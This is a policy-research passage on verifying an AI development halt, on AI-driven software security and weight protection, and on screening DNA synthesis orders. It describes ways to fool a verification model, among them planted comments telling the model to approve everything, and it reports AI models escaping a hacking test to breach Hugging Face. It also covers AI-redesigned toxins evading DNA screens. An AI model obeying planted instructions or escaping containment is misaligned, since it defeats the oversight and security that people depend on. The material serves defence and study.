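*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from MIRI, describes a design that avoids shared chips. Each side puts its own computer into a sealed environment at the operator's site. Both computers receive the same evidence, and a verdict leaves only if they agree on it. A disagreement triggers an investigation, so the operator's computer can't block an unfavourable verdict unnoticed. The parts that both sides have to trust are simple, such as the glass fibre splitters that copy a light signal. Either side can check these under a microscope.

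The two sides could go further and each bring their own model, since two copies of one model would have the same hidden flaws and two different models are less likely to. But different models would disagree more often about borderline code, and the sides would have to investigate each disagreement.

### How an operator could fool the model

The simplest way to cheat is to leave the forbidden code out of the submission. Cankaya's system makes this harder with network taps and random checks, in which the operator must produce data that match recorded fingerprints of the traffic. These checks tie the submitted code to work the chips actually did, but only on chips that inspectors already monitor.

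An operator could also disguise the code by spreading a new method over many files, giving the parts misleading names, or adding comments that instruct the model to approve everything. Shumailov and colleagues point out that with an open model, an attacker can test such tricks in private until one works. Using a secret model would prevent that, but the operator would then have to trust software it had never seen.

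Cankaya proposes keeping the evidence and checking it again years later with newer software, so a cheat would have to fool programs that don't exist yet. This protection would be weaker during a halt because nobody would be training more capable general models. The checking software could improve only through better prompts and pipelines.

Some checks should be done by ordinary code rather than by a model's judgment. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to verify solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle, it was right only 35% of the time. It did better at writing a program to check them. Current models are far stronger, but ordinary code should still handle exact comparisons, such as whether two files are identical.

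### What a verdict gives away

A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit of information. Copying a one-terabyte model this way would take eight trillion verdicts, so the weights are safe. Algorithmic secrets are less safe because, as Scher notes, they are often small pieces of knowledge. Four well-chosen questions are enough to find out which of 16 known techniques a company uses. Both sides would therefore have to agree in advance on what inspectors can ask and limit the number of questions.

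Malfunctions can leak information too. Cankaya warns that the inspector's computer could be rigged to fail as a one-bit signal, and proposes limiting the number of faults. The limit has to be very tight, because which check fails also carries information. If one job in a million fails, which job it was can convey about 20 bits. Releasing a single verdict for the whole batch would prevent most of this leak, but after a bad verdict inspectors would have to search a million jobs.

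### AI auditors and negotiators

Other proposals would give the AI more freedom. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI auditor that two organisations hire together. It would go through one side's confidential data, ask for anything that seemed missing, and report its conclusions to both sides. It would also report whether it had enough access and whether anyone had tried to mislead it.

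An AI auditor that decides what to investigate next is a general agent. It could follow leads that a fixed pipeline would miss, but a hostile operator would also have more ways to manipulate it. Forethought, a research organisation, considers confidential auditing technically difficult because the most useful versions need very high reliability, and suggests starting with legal and financial audits.

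Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) even suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce parts of a treaty. Relying on AI for enforcement fits badly with a halt, whose purpose is to keep people from depending on autonomous systems they can't control.

AI could also help governments reach an agreement. In Forethought's design, each side explains its priorities to its own AI delegate, and a neutral system looks for deals that both would accept. Forethought concedes that each side would sometimes gain by lying to the neutral system, and that the security needed for high-stakes talks does not exist yet. A more modest, fixed pipeline could score a list of draft clauses against each government's private priorities and release only those acceptable to both. Diplomats would handle the rest of the negotiation.

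### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades. A warhead's radiation can show that it is real but can also reveal its design. Researchers therefore developed the information barrier, a detector whose electronics compare the reading with an agreed standard and show only a green or red light. They have demonstrated such devices, but no treaty has yet relied on one to authenticate warheads.

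Inspectors have used simpler instruments. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart, because their warheads were arranged differently. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear verification works because trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. Power monitoring allows this kind of check to some extent, much more than a model's classification of code as a new training method does.

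Cankaya writes that researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A language model running on a GPU is far more complicated than a device with a red and a green light. This is a strong argument against relying on one shared box, so Cankaya uses two computers that check each other.

Machine learning has a clearer role in sorting evidence. The organisation that monitors for nuclear tests uses computers to work out which signals from its worldwide network of sensors come from the same event. In 2013, Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth reported that their statistical model, NET-VISA, missed about 60% fewer events than the automatic system then in use and found some that human analysts had missed. Analysts still review the results, and under the test-ban treaty, governments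 judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, has worked on similar software for its surveillance cameras. The software picks out images that may show something important, and inspectors decide what happened. Both systems are narrow, and neither determines whether anyone cheated. Code review under a halt could divide the work the same way, but a general model would have to do the sorting.

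Better sorting does not produce an agreement, though. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political and that AI will probably be no different.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. The talks also stalled on other points, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

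*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this case to argue that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not scientific results. A made-up example shows why science could not settle the question. If there were 100 unexplained events in a year and ten were secret tests, three random inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. The calculation does not show whether 53% is enough, or whether the improvement is worth four more opportunities for espionage.

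Daley thinks AI makes this worse. Software that finds forbidden training in usage records can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing is, especially if analysts combine the records with satellite images and hiring data. Operators also have to worry about what future systems could extract from records they share today. They respond by sharing less, which leaves more doubt about whether they are complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows again.

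Harack (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets.

Sealed intermediaries weaken one link in Daley's chain. He asks for "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's system comes close in theory, because the raw data stay in the building and the operator receives a copy of everything that leaves. If something similar had existed for site visits in 1963, seven visits might have looked less dangerous to Moscow. But Daley considers such filtering unproven against a hostile state, and it would not limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

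The sealed model also gives opponents something new to doubt. Critics of the test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, which was possible, though nobody knew how practical it was. Critics of a halt could likewise always point to some disguise that might fool the model, and nobody could prove them wrong. A bare verdict would not help a government much with a sceptical legislature, since it couldn't show the evidence.

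Daley proposes testing the tools jointly before governments commit to positions. Scientists took two decades to do this for the test ban, so he wants much shorter cycles for AI. Testers would work from an agreed set of threats, replicate results independently, and report the remaining uncertainty. For code review, the most useful test would have each side's best programmers try to get restricted research past the sealed model.

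## Hardening software and protecting model weights

A halt could fail even if inspectors watched every declared chip, because a thief could copy the file containing the leader's best model weights. A rival with those weights could skip the training run that inspectors are watching for and start improving the stolen model immediately, which would eliminate the leader's head start.

Ordinary software needs protection too. Hospitals and power grids depend on it, and so would the monitors and sealed computers that verify the halt. Attackers will not give up the agents they already have. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could fully take over small, weakly defended corporate networks in simulations. Anthropic had restricted access to the model, but its *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in May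 that many companies would soon have equally capable models.

### Six steps from flaw to repair

Defenders have to choose which code to examine, find a flaw, confirm it is real, write a patch, test it, and install it on every affected machine. A bounded system can do at least part of each step.

| Step | Bounded system that could do it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choose code | A script that lists every file, or a model that ranks files by risk | Cost of examining millions of lines |
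| Find a flaw | A fuzzer, or a fixed pipeline that prompts a model with one file at a time | Flaws that involve several files or break unwritten rules |
| Confirm it | Ordinary software that runs an attack input and records the result | Flaws that don't cause a crash |
| Write a patch | A fixed pipeline around a general model | Patches that hide the symptom |
| Test the patch | Existing tests and more fuzzing | Behaviour that no test covers |
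| Install it | Automatic updates | Machines whose owners can't easily interrupt them |

A fuzzer, which doesn't need AI, feeds a program millions of altered inputs and records any that make it crash. Defenders usually combine it with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program as soon as it reads or writes outside its own memory. A sanitizer's crash report almost always points to a real flaw, so confirming this type of flaw is nearly automatic.

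### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested most of these steps in a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code for them. The systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues later analysed the contest's records in *SoK* (2026) and counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

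Published percentages differ because DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total to 63. The teams found 77% and patched 61% of the original total, or 86% and 68% of the corrected one. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of those the teams identified. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found. These figures combine the results of all seven systems, so no single system did this well.

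The average cost was about $152 per competition task, including tasks where a system failed, so the cost per successful repair was higher.

For about 143 hours, nobody could operate or fix the systems. They ran on an isolated network that connected them only to the contest server, the language models and the files needed to build the software. DARPA calls this full autonomy, though a fixed pipeline can also run that long without an operator. For a halt, it matters more how far the language models chose their own next steps, and this varied widely between teams.

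| Team | Design | Points for finding flaws in C | Points for finding flaws in Java | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many independent methods combined | 52.6 | 27.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Set workflow, with models for subtasks | 31.0 | 21.3 | 219.4 |
| Theori | Mainly language-model agents | 22.7 | 31.6 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | Mainly language models, despite the name | 22.6 | 29.7 | 153.7 |
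| Shellphish | 53 components of many kinds | 31.4 | 16.5 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mainly fuzzing | 49.1 | 21.1 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Mainly fuzzing | 1.5 | 0.0 | 9.6 |

The fuzzing-led system from 42-b3yond-6ug nearly matched the winner at finding flaws in C, where memory errors are common. The C scores are hard to compare, though, because the Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped working partway through, before the organisers had released many of the easier C flaws. In Java, the two entries that relied mainly on language models did best. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission software.

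Zhang and colleagues separately tested a fuzzer without a language model. When they pointed it at the right parts of each program, it found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The teams found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed. Some could be triggered only by an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form. A fuzzer's random changes rarely produce valid input of this kind, but a language model can read the code and work out which inputs it accepts.

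The second-place entry, from Trail of Bits, is the most encouraging for bounded systems. Its designers divided the job into set subtasks, used language models only where older tools fell short, and avoided the most advanced reasoning models. The models had some freedom within a subtask, so the system wasn't a purely fixed pipeline. Theori gave its agents much more freedom and scored slightly higher before penalties, but fell to third because it submitted too many wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that just applied the basic tools reliably would have ranked in the top three.

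### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Language models have improved greatly since that contest. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general model that had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the search. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies then each searched one file, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy worked in a sealed environment without internet access, where it could read the code, run the program, add debugging tools and change its approach. A final copy checked whether the reported flaw was real and important.

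The outer steps could run as a fixed pipeline, but the model acts as an agent when it works on each file, because it decides what to try next. The sealed environment limits what the agent can affect.

One of its finds, a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, is the kind that fuzzing misses. FFmpeg, which many video services use, divides each frame into slices and records which slice each block of the picture belongs to. In those records, 65,535 means that the block has no slice yet. Real videos use a handful of slices, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them. Slices are numbered from zero, so the last one is number 65,535. The program then treats an empty entry as a neighbouring block and writes outside its memory. A fuzzer that altered videos at random would almost never build such a frame.

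A thousand runs searching the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

The model was also much better at attacking software. It turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues had not trained it for this and attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A halt would stop those improvements for attackers who obey it or depend on companies that do, but defenders would lose them too.

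Anthropic responded by giving about 50 organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Within a month, they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its figures. Two security companies had already run tests that bear on part of this dispute.

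### Locating a flaw and recognising one

AISLE and Semgrep both sell security products built around other companies' models, so they gain if customers decide that the surrounding system matters more than the model. Their results looked contradictory at first, mainly because they gave the models different amounts of help.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, tested eight cheaper models on a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the operating system FreeBSD. A function copies login data from the network into a 128-byte block of memory without checking the data's length, much like the message-copying program with room for 256 characters. Fort gave the models this function and told them that the length came from the network. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

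Recognising a flaw is less useful if a model also reports flaws in sound code. Fort later tested models on the repaired function, three times each. Of the six models in the published results, five reported a flaw at least once, and three did so every time. The eight models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on how numbers wrap around when they get too large, and only one worked out the complete chain of errors.

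Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test with five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When Semgrep gave the models the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, they named the flaw as their main finding in only 2 of 40 runs. When it gave them only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified how the flaw worked in every run.

A current model can often recognise a flaw in a short piece of code, but it may not notice the same flaw among a thousand other lines. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, emphasises that AISLE's first test did not show that running a cheap model on a large program would match Mythos's results.

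Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that is almost a fixed pipeline. For each file, a cheap model writes a short briefing, a second call looks for flaws, and further calls try to refute any it reports. The model can request text searches of the program, but it can't run code or choose which file comes next.

| Test on the FreeBSD flaw | Help given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The function, plus where the data came from | 8 of 8 models recognised it |
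| Semgrep | The function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised it in all 16 runs |
| Semgrep | The whole file | Main finding in 2 of 40 runs, mentioned at all in 10 |
| Fort, pipeline | The whole file, in set steps | Detected in 13 of 18 runs |

The last two rows suggest that a well-designed pipeline can make up for much of the missing help. They aren't directly comparable, because the companies used different models and scoring, and Fort had tuned the prompts for this type of flaw. But the pipeline also did not flag the repaired version in 17 of 18 runs.

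Fort ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. This left hundreds of candidates, and people examined the best 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Some were real bugs, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and a memory error about 26 years old. The FreeBSD work, a scan of OpenBSD and the tests cost less than $100 in total model fees.

Such a scan is useful only if it raises few false alarms. A pipeline that wrongly flagged 1% of 35,000 files would produce 350 false leads, which a small team could check. If it wrongly flagged 30%, as some models might without the refutation step, it would produce 10,500, and the reports would go unread.

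But the simple pipeline could reliably detect only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's more elaborate system had found in the encryption library OpenSSL. Fort expects that it would also miss many complex flaws in a program's logic.

### Flaws that don't cause a crash

Logic flaws are harder to find because nothing crashes. A web application might let a customer read someone else's invoice by changing a number in the URL. A tool can find this flaw only if it has information about who should be allowed to see which invoice.

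Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) tested models on 144 real flaws of this kind. Mythos was usually right when it reported a flaw, but it found only 20 of the 144. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 6.5 times as many in the best of three harnesses (the software that selects code for the model and handles its replies) as in the worst. The ranking of models is weak evidence of which is better, because Semgrep's own harness was among those tested and Mythos ran only in a product designed to look for many other flaws. The effect of the harness is more relevant here, since developers could still improve harnesses during a halt.

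Anthropic compared methods more directly, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (December 4, 2026). The company gave Mythos 5 old versions of four programs that contained 21 known logic flaws. In half the trials, it also told the model which rule the code violated.

| Method | Flaws found from code alone, out of 21 | Flaws found when told the rule |
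|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| Model tries to prove informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzer with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 2 confirmed |

Fuzzing and symbolic execution, which traces what a program would do with whole classes of inputs at once, are the two methods that rely most on older tools. Neither found anything when the model had to work out the rule for itself. The agent did best in that setting, which is the best evidence so far that letting a model choose its own approach helps it find the hardest flaws.

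The agent's advantage disappeared once the model was given the rule. Informal proof then found every flaw, and it seems easy to fit into a fixed pipeline because the task is the same for each rule. Defenders without agents could therefore make up much of the difference by having programmers write down what their software is supposed to do, although they would have to do this for a lot of old code.

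Better models also found many more flaws. With the agent method and no hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 flaws, Opus 4.5 found 5 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this gain may come from memory, since recent models could recall many of the older flaws without seeing any code. But on the nine flaws that no model recalled, the three models still found 0, 1 and 5 respectively. A halt would end this kind of progress, so the quality of the models in use when it began would matter for years.

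### Why most reported flaws stay open

Checking and patching software flaws now lag behind finding them. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by November 2. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software, some without an outside check, and knew of 629 patches.

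In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the figures for May 22 as 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3. At that patching rate, the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take nearly four years to clear, even if Anthropic reported no more.

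The numbers are rough, partly because Anthropic probably misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger in September and found 421 patches in one and 202 in the other. Garrity also found that Claude had rated the severity of 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The queue is long by either patch count, and overrated flaws make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first.

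Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. AI could help by writing the patches too, but automatic tests do not catch all the bad ones. Zhang and colleagues gave the flaws from DARPA's contest to Claude Code, a coding agent, running a model from early 2025. Its patches for 53 of them passed every automatic check, but two human reviewers found that 20 of the 53 were wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and one made an image library draw edges in the wrong colours.

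In the contest itself, the five teams whose accuracy Zhang and colleagues discuss got between 23% and 100% of their submitted patches right. The more accurate systems tended to try several attack inputs against each patch, fuzz the patched program, or have a model criticise the result. A fixed pipeline can include all these checks. Newer models should also write better patches, but someone who knows the program still has to approve them.

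A patch protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic's dashboard doesn't track installation. Publishing a patch also reveals where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can turn known flaws into working attacks before most users have updated. When updates are slow, an attacker with an agent could therefore exploit the flaw much faster than a human team could.

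Companies patch their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of one Anthropic product used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The leading actor could likewise patch the systems that guard its weights, and could repair its own copies of open-source software without waiting for the maintainers. It has much less control over hospitals and power companies.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

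Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders should stop racing to patch flaws and instead prove that whole types of flaw are absent. Galois sells formal verification, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion, but the backlog of unpatched flaws strengthens its case.

The program with room for 256 characters shows how such a proof works. Suppose a programmer adds a line that rejects any message longer than 256 characters. The specification, which is the property to prove, is that no message makes the program write past position 256. If a message has more than 256 characters, the program rejects it and writes nothing. If it has 256 or fewer, the last position the program writes to equals the message's length, which is at most 256. The proof therefore covers every possible message, which testers could not do even by trying a million.

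A formal proof breaks this argument into tiny steps in a language a computer can read. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. This checking is mechanical, even when the steps are very difficult to find.

The language model that writes the proofs does not have to be trustworthy because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small piece of ordinary code that people can examine. Lean, the most prominent proof language, has had bugs, but *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) notes that programmers have written several independent versions of its core, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

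Formal verification therefore suits a halt unusually well. A fixed pipeline can pass the model's proof to the checker, return any error messages and request another attempt. The model needs to be good at mathematics, but it only needs to write text. Even a rival's model would work, as long as people choose the specification and the checker.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a library, would not cause a crash under stated conditions. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs. The proofs cover the machine code, so they would also catch errors the compiler introduced when translating the source code.

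The work also found flaws that years of testing had missed. One flaw in an image decoder appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination fuzzers rarely test. When Claude found a flaw, it repaired the code and proved the new version correct.

Human experts needed 20 person-years to verify the operating-system kernel seL4, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The comparison makes the new project look somewhat better than it is, because the seL4 proof covers the kernel's behavior in detail, while most of the new proofs rule out only certain failures. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on RISC-V processors, in a simplified model of Linux, with inputs up to a set size. Most servers use other processors, and a proof about one version of the machine code does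 not apply to another.

The specification is the weak point. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how a program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything users will do. A proof that the invoice program never crashes wouldn't stop a customer from reading other people's invoices. The checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong property, so if a model writes the specification, people have to read it carefully, though this is still far less work than reading the proof.

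### Keeping thieves away from the weights

Secure software protects weights only in part, since a thief can also bribe an employee or tamper with hardware. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND define five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers who spend limited effort on a target, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 their top-priority operations.

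A leading actor that enforces a halt would need level 5, because a rival state that can't train frontier models would make stealing one a top priority. The RAND team judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its main recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hardening the software through which staff use them, none of which requires a general agent.

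Limiting how fast data can leave a secure cluster is another simple defence. If the cluster can send out at most 100 kilobytes a second, enough for roughly 25,000 tokens of text, a thief who used the entire connection would need 116 days to copy a one-terabyte model. At 10 megabytes a second, the copy would take 28 hours. An ordinary program can enforce the limit by counting bytes, but the limit would not stop an insider who carried out a drive.

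A halt would make some model weights easier to protect. While companies are racing, researchers need constant access to the newest weights. A leading company that has stopped could move its strongest unreleased model to disconnected machines, or delete it. Models that serve the public would remain more exposed, because copies have to run on many connected servers.

In July 2026, an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores a large share of the world's open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers, and the intruder then collected passwords and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) identifies the intruder as OpenAI models that had escaped from a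 test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

Hugging Face used a language model to sort security alerts, which helped reveal the intrusion. Analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. A fixed pipeline can easily handle alert sorting by asking a model the same question about each alert. Reconstructing an attack takes more judgment about what to look at next, but it only requires reading the logs. A pipeline with read-only access could probably do much of it, though nobody has published a comparison with agents.

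The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Nvidia and other companies cited the incident in support of open models for defenders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that open models may sometimes help attackers more than defenders. The more practical lesson for a halt is that defenders should, before an attack, choose and test a model they can run themselves. A capability freeze would permit this, but a rule that withdrew agents would need to exempt at least the log-reading pipeline.

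Some of the most valuable targets for verification are in the hardware. In the tests that Help Net Security reported in December, Anthropic's agents found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security component for data center chips. The flaw could have let Caliptra run unverified firmware. Operators would rely on components like this to keep weights encrypted, and foreign inspectors would use them to confirm which software a chip had loaded. These components are small and change less often than an operating system, so their code is among the first that a leading actor should try to prove correct.

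## Preventing and detecting biological attacks

Under a capability freeze, people could keep using existing general models and many narrower models that design proteins and genomes. Some of these could help someone prepare a biological attack. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, reports that anyone trying to build a bioweapon with AI still faces many hurdles. One expert it quotes expects the risk to be much higher in a year unless someone intervenes.

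An engineered pandemic could also end political support for the halt. A government facing one would want any AI system that might speed up a vaccine, and opponents of the halt would argue that more capable models could have saved lives. If AI had visibly helped the attackers, support for the halt might grow instead. In either case, closed borders would make it hard for inspectors to reach foreign data centers.

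Someone who designs a dangerous sequence on a computer still has to turn it into physical DNA, usually by ordering it from a company. If nobody stops the order, defenders depend on detecting the outbreak early and having a treatment for it.

### How a supplier checks an order

DNA suppliers compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A gene's DNA specifies a chain of amino acids, which folds into a protein. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that suppliers compare both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because different strings of DNA can produce the same protein. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the match is close enough, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

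Sequence similarity is an imperfect sign of danger because harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the leading similarity search tool, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin.

The opposite error, missing a dangerous sequence, matters more. What a protein does depends largely on its shape, and very different chains of amino acids can fold into similar shapes. Evolution has produced only a few of these chains, and protein design models can find others, as they did with esmGFP, a harmless protein that glows green. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) reports that its sequence differs significantly from those of natural proteins, but laboratory tests confirmed that it glows. If someone redesigned a toxin in the same way, a similarity search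 might find no match.

### The Microsoft test

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several screening companies tested this danger in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They used three open-source models to write 76,080 variants of 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). They sent the sequences to four developers of screening software. The team used a structure prediction model to estimate which variants would keep the original shape and so might still work, without making any of the proteins.

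*'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants before the fix. The team kept the problem secret while the developers updated their software. Average detection then rose to 72%, but this figure seems to cover every variant, including many that probably would not work. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) reports that the updated tools detected an average of 97% of the variants more likely to work.

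The 97% figure relies on computer predictions of which proteins would work. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins, suggests that the design models may not yet be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the updated tools, so the remaining 3% is probably less dangerous than it sounds. But the result comes partly from people who sell the tools, and outsiders have to apply for access to the sequences, which slows independent checks.

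In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the same group tested the four tools on short pieces of the redesigned genes, since a customer may order less than a whole gene. They cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 pieces. Two tools did well without further changes. Another missed many dangerous pieces, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. They conclude that the updated tools work against today's widely used design models but would fail against a model that could make working proteins with hardly any resemblance to natural ones.

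### Predicting what a protein does

An alternative is to predict the function of each protein a customer orders, whatever it looks like. Nobody can do this reliably for every protein, but Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond sequence similarity* that a supplier only has to rule out a known set of harmful functions, which is an easier problem.

Abel and colleagues propose a small classifier for each protein function. Its developers would train it on proteins known to have that function, computer-generated variants of them, and a wide range of proteins that lack it. For each order, the classifier would rule out the function, flag it as probable, or return an inconclusive result. An expert would review the order in the last two cases. Abel and colleagues would start with toxins, because scientists understand fairly well how a toxin's structure produces its effect.

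Developers could test each of these very narrow systems thoroughly, but false alarms add up when many are used together. If a supplier runs 100 classifiers that each wrongly flag one harmless order in 1,000, and their errors are independent, about 9.5% of harmless orders will trigger at least one classifier. Abel and colleagues therefore expect suppliers to move gradually toward models that predict several properties at once.

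A small experiment shows that the approach can work. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, a research hackathon paper, Amanfu combined a model trained on DNA with one trained on proteins and tested them on 4,060 toxin and harmless sequences. The training data excluded close relatives of the test sequences. The combination detected 85.8% of the toxins with a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 72% for the DNA model alone. The updated similarity tools detected 97%, but this test was different and probably harder, since the models couldn't rely on a close match. A supplier would do best to run both kinds of software.

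In July 2026 none of the function-predicting tools was ready for suppliers to use. They may never work well on very short pieces of DNA, which contain too little information. For those pieces, screeners would also have to consider the customer and the customer's other orders. A person would make the decision, but a fixed pipeline could gather the information, for example by checking whether the customer's institution exists and has published related research.

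### Most suppliers don't visibly screen

Better screening software stops dangerous orders only at the suppliers that use it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. If an attacker chose among 700 suppliers at random, and only those 69 screened, tools that detect 97% of dangerous orders would stop the attacker about 9.6% of the time. Raising detection to 99% would increase that to 9.8%, while getting 80% of suppliers to screen with the existing tools would increase it to 78%.

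The real odds could be better, because large companies are more likely to screen and some small ones may do so without announcing it, or worse, because attackers don't choose suppliers at random. Having screening software is also not enough to stop dangerous orders. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a made-up organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 in the industry's screening consortium.

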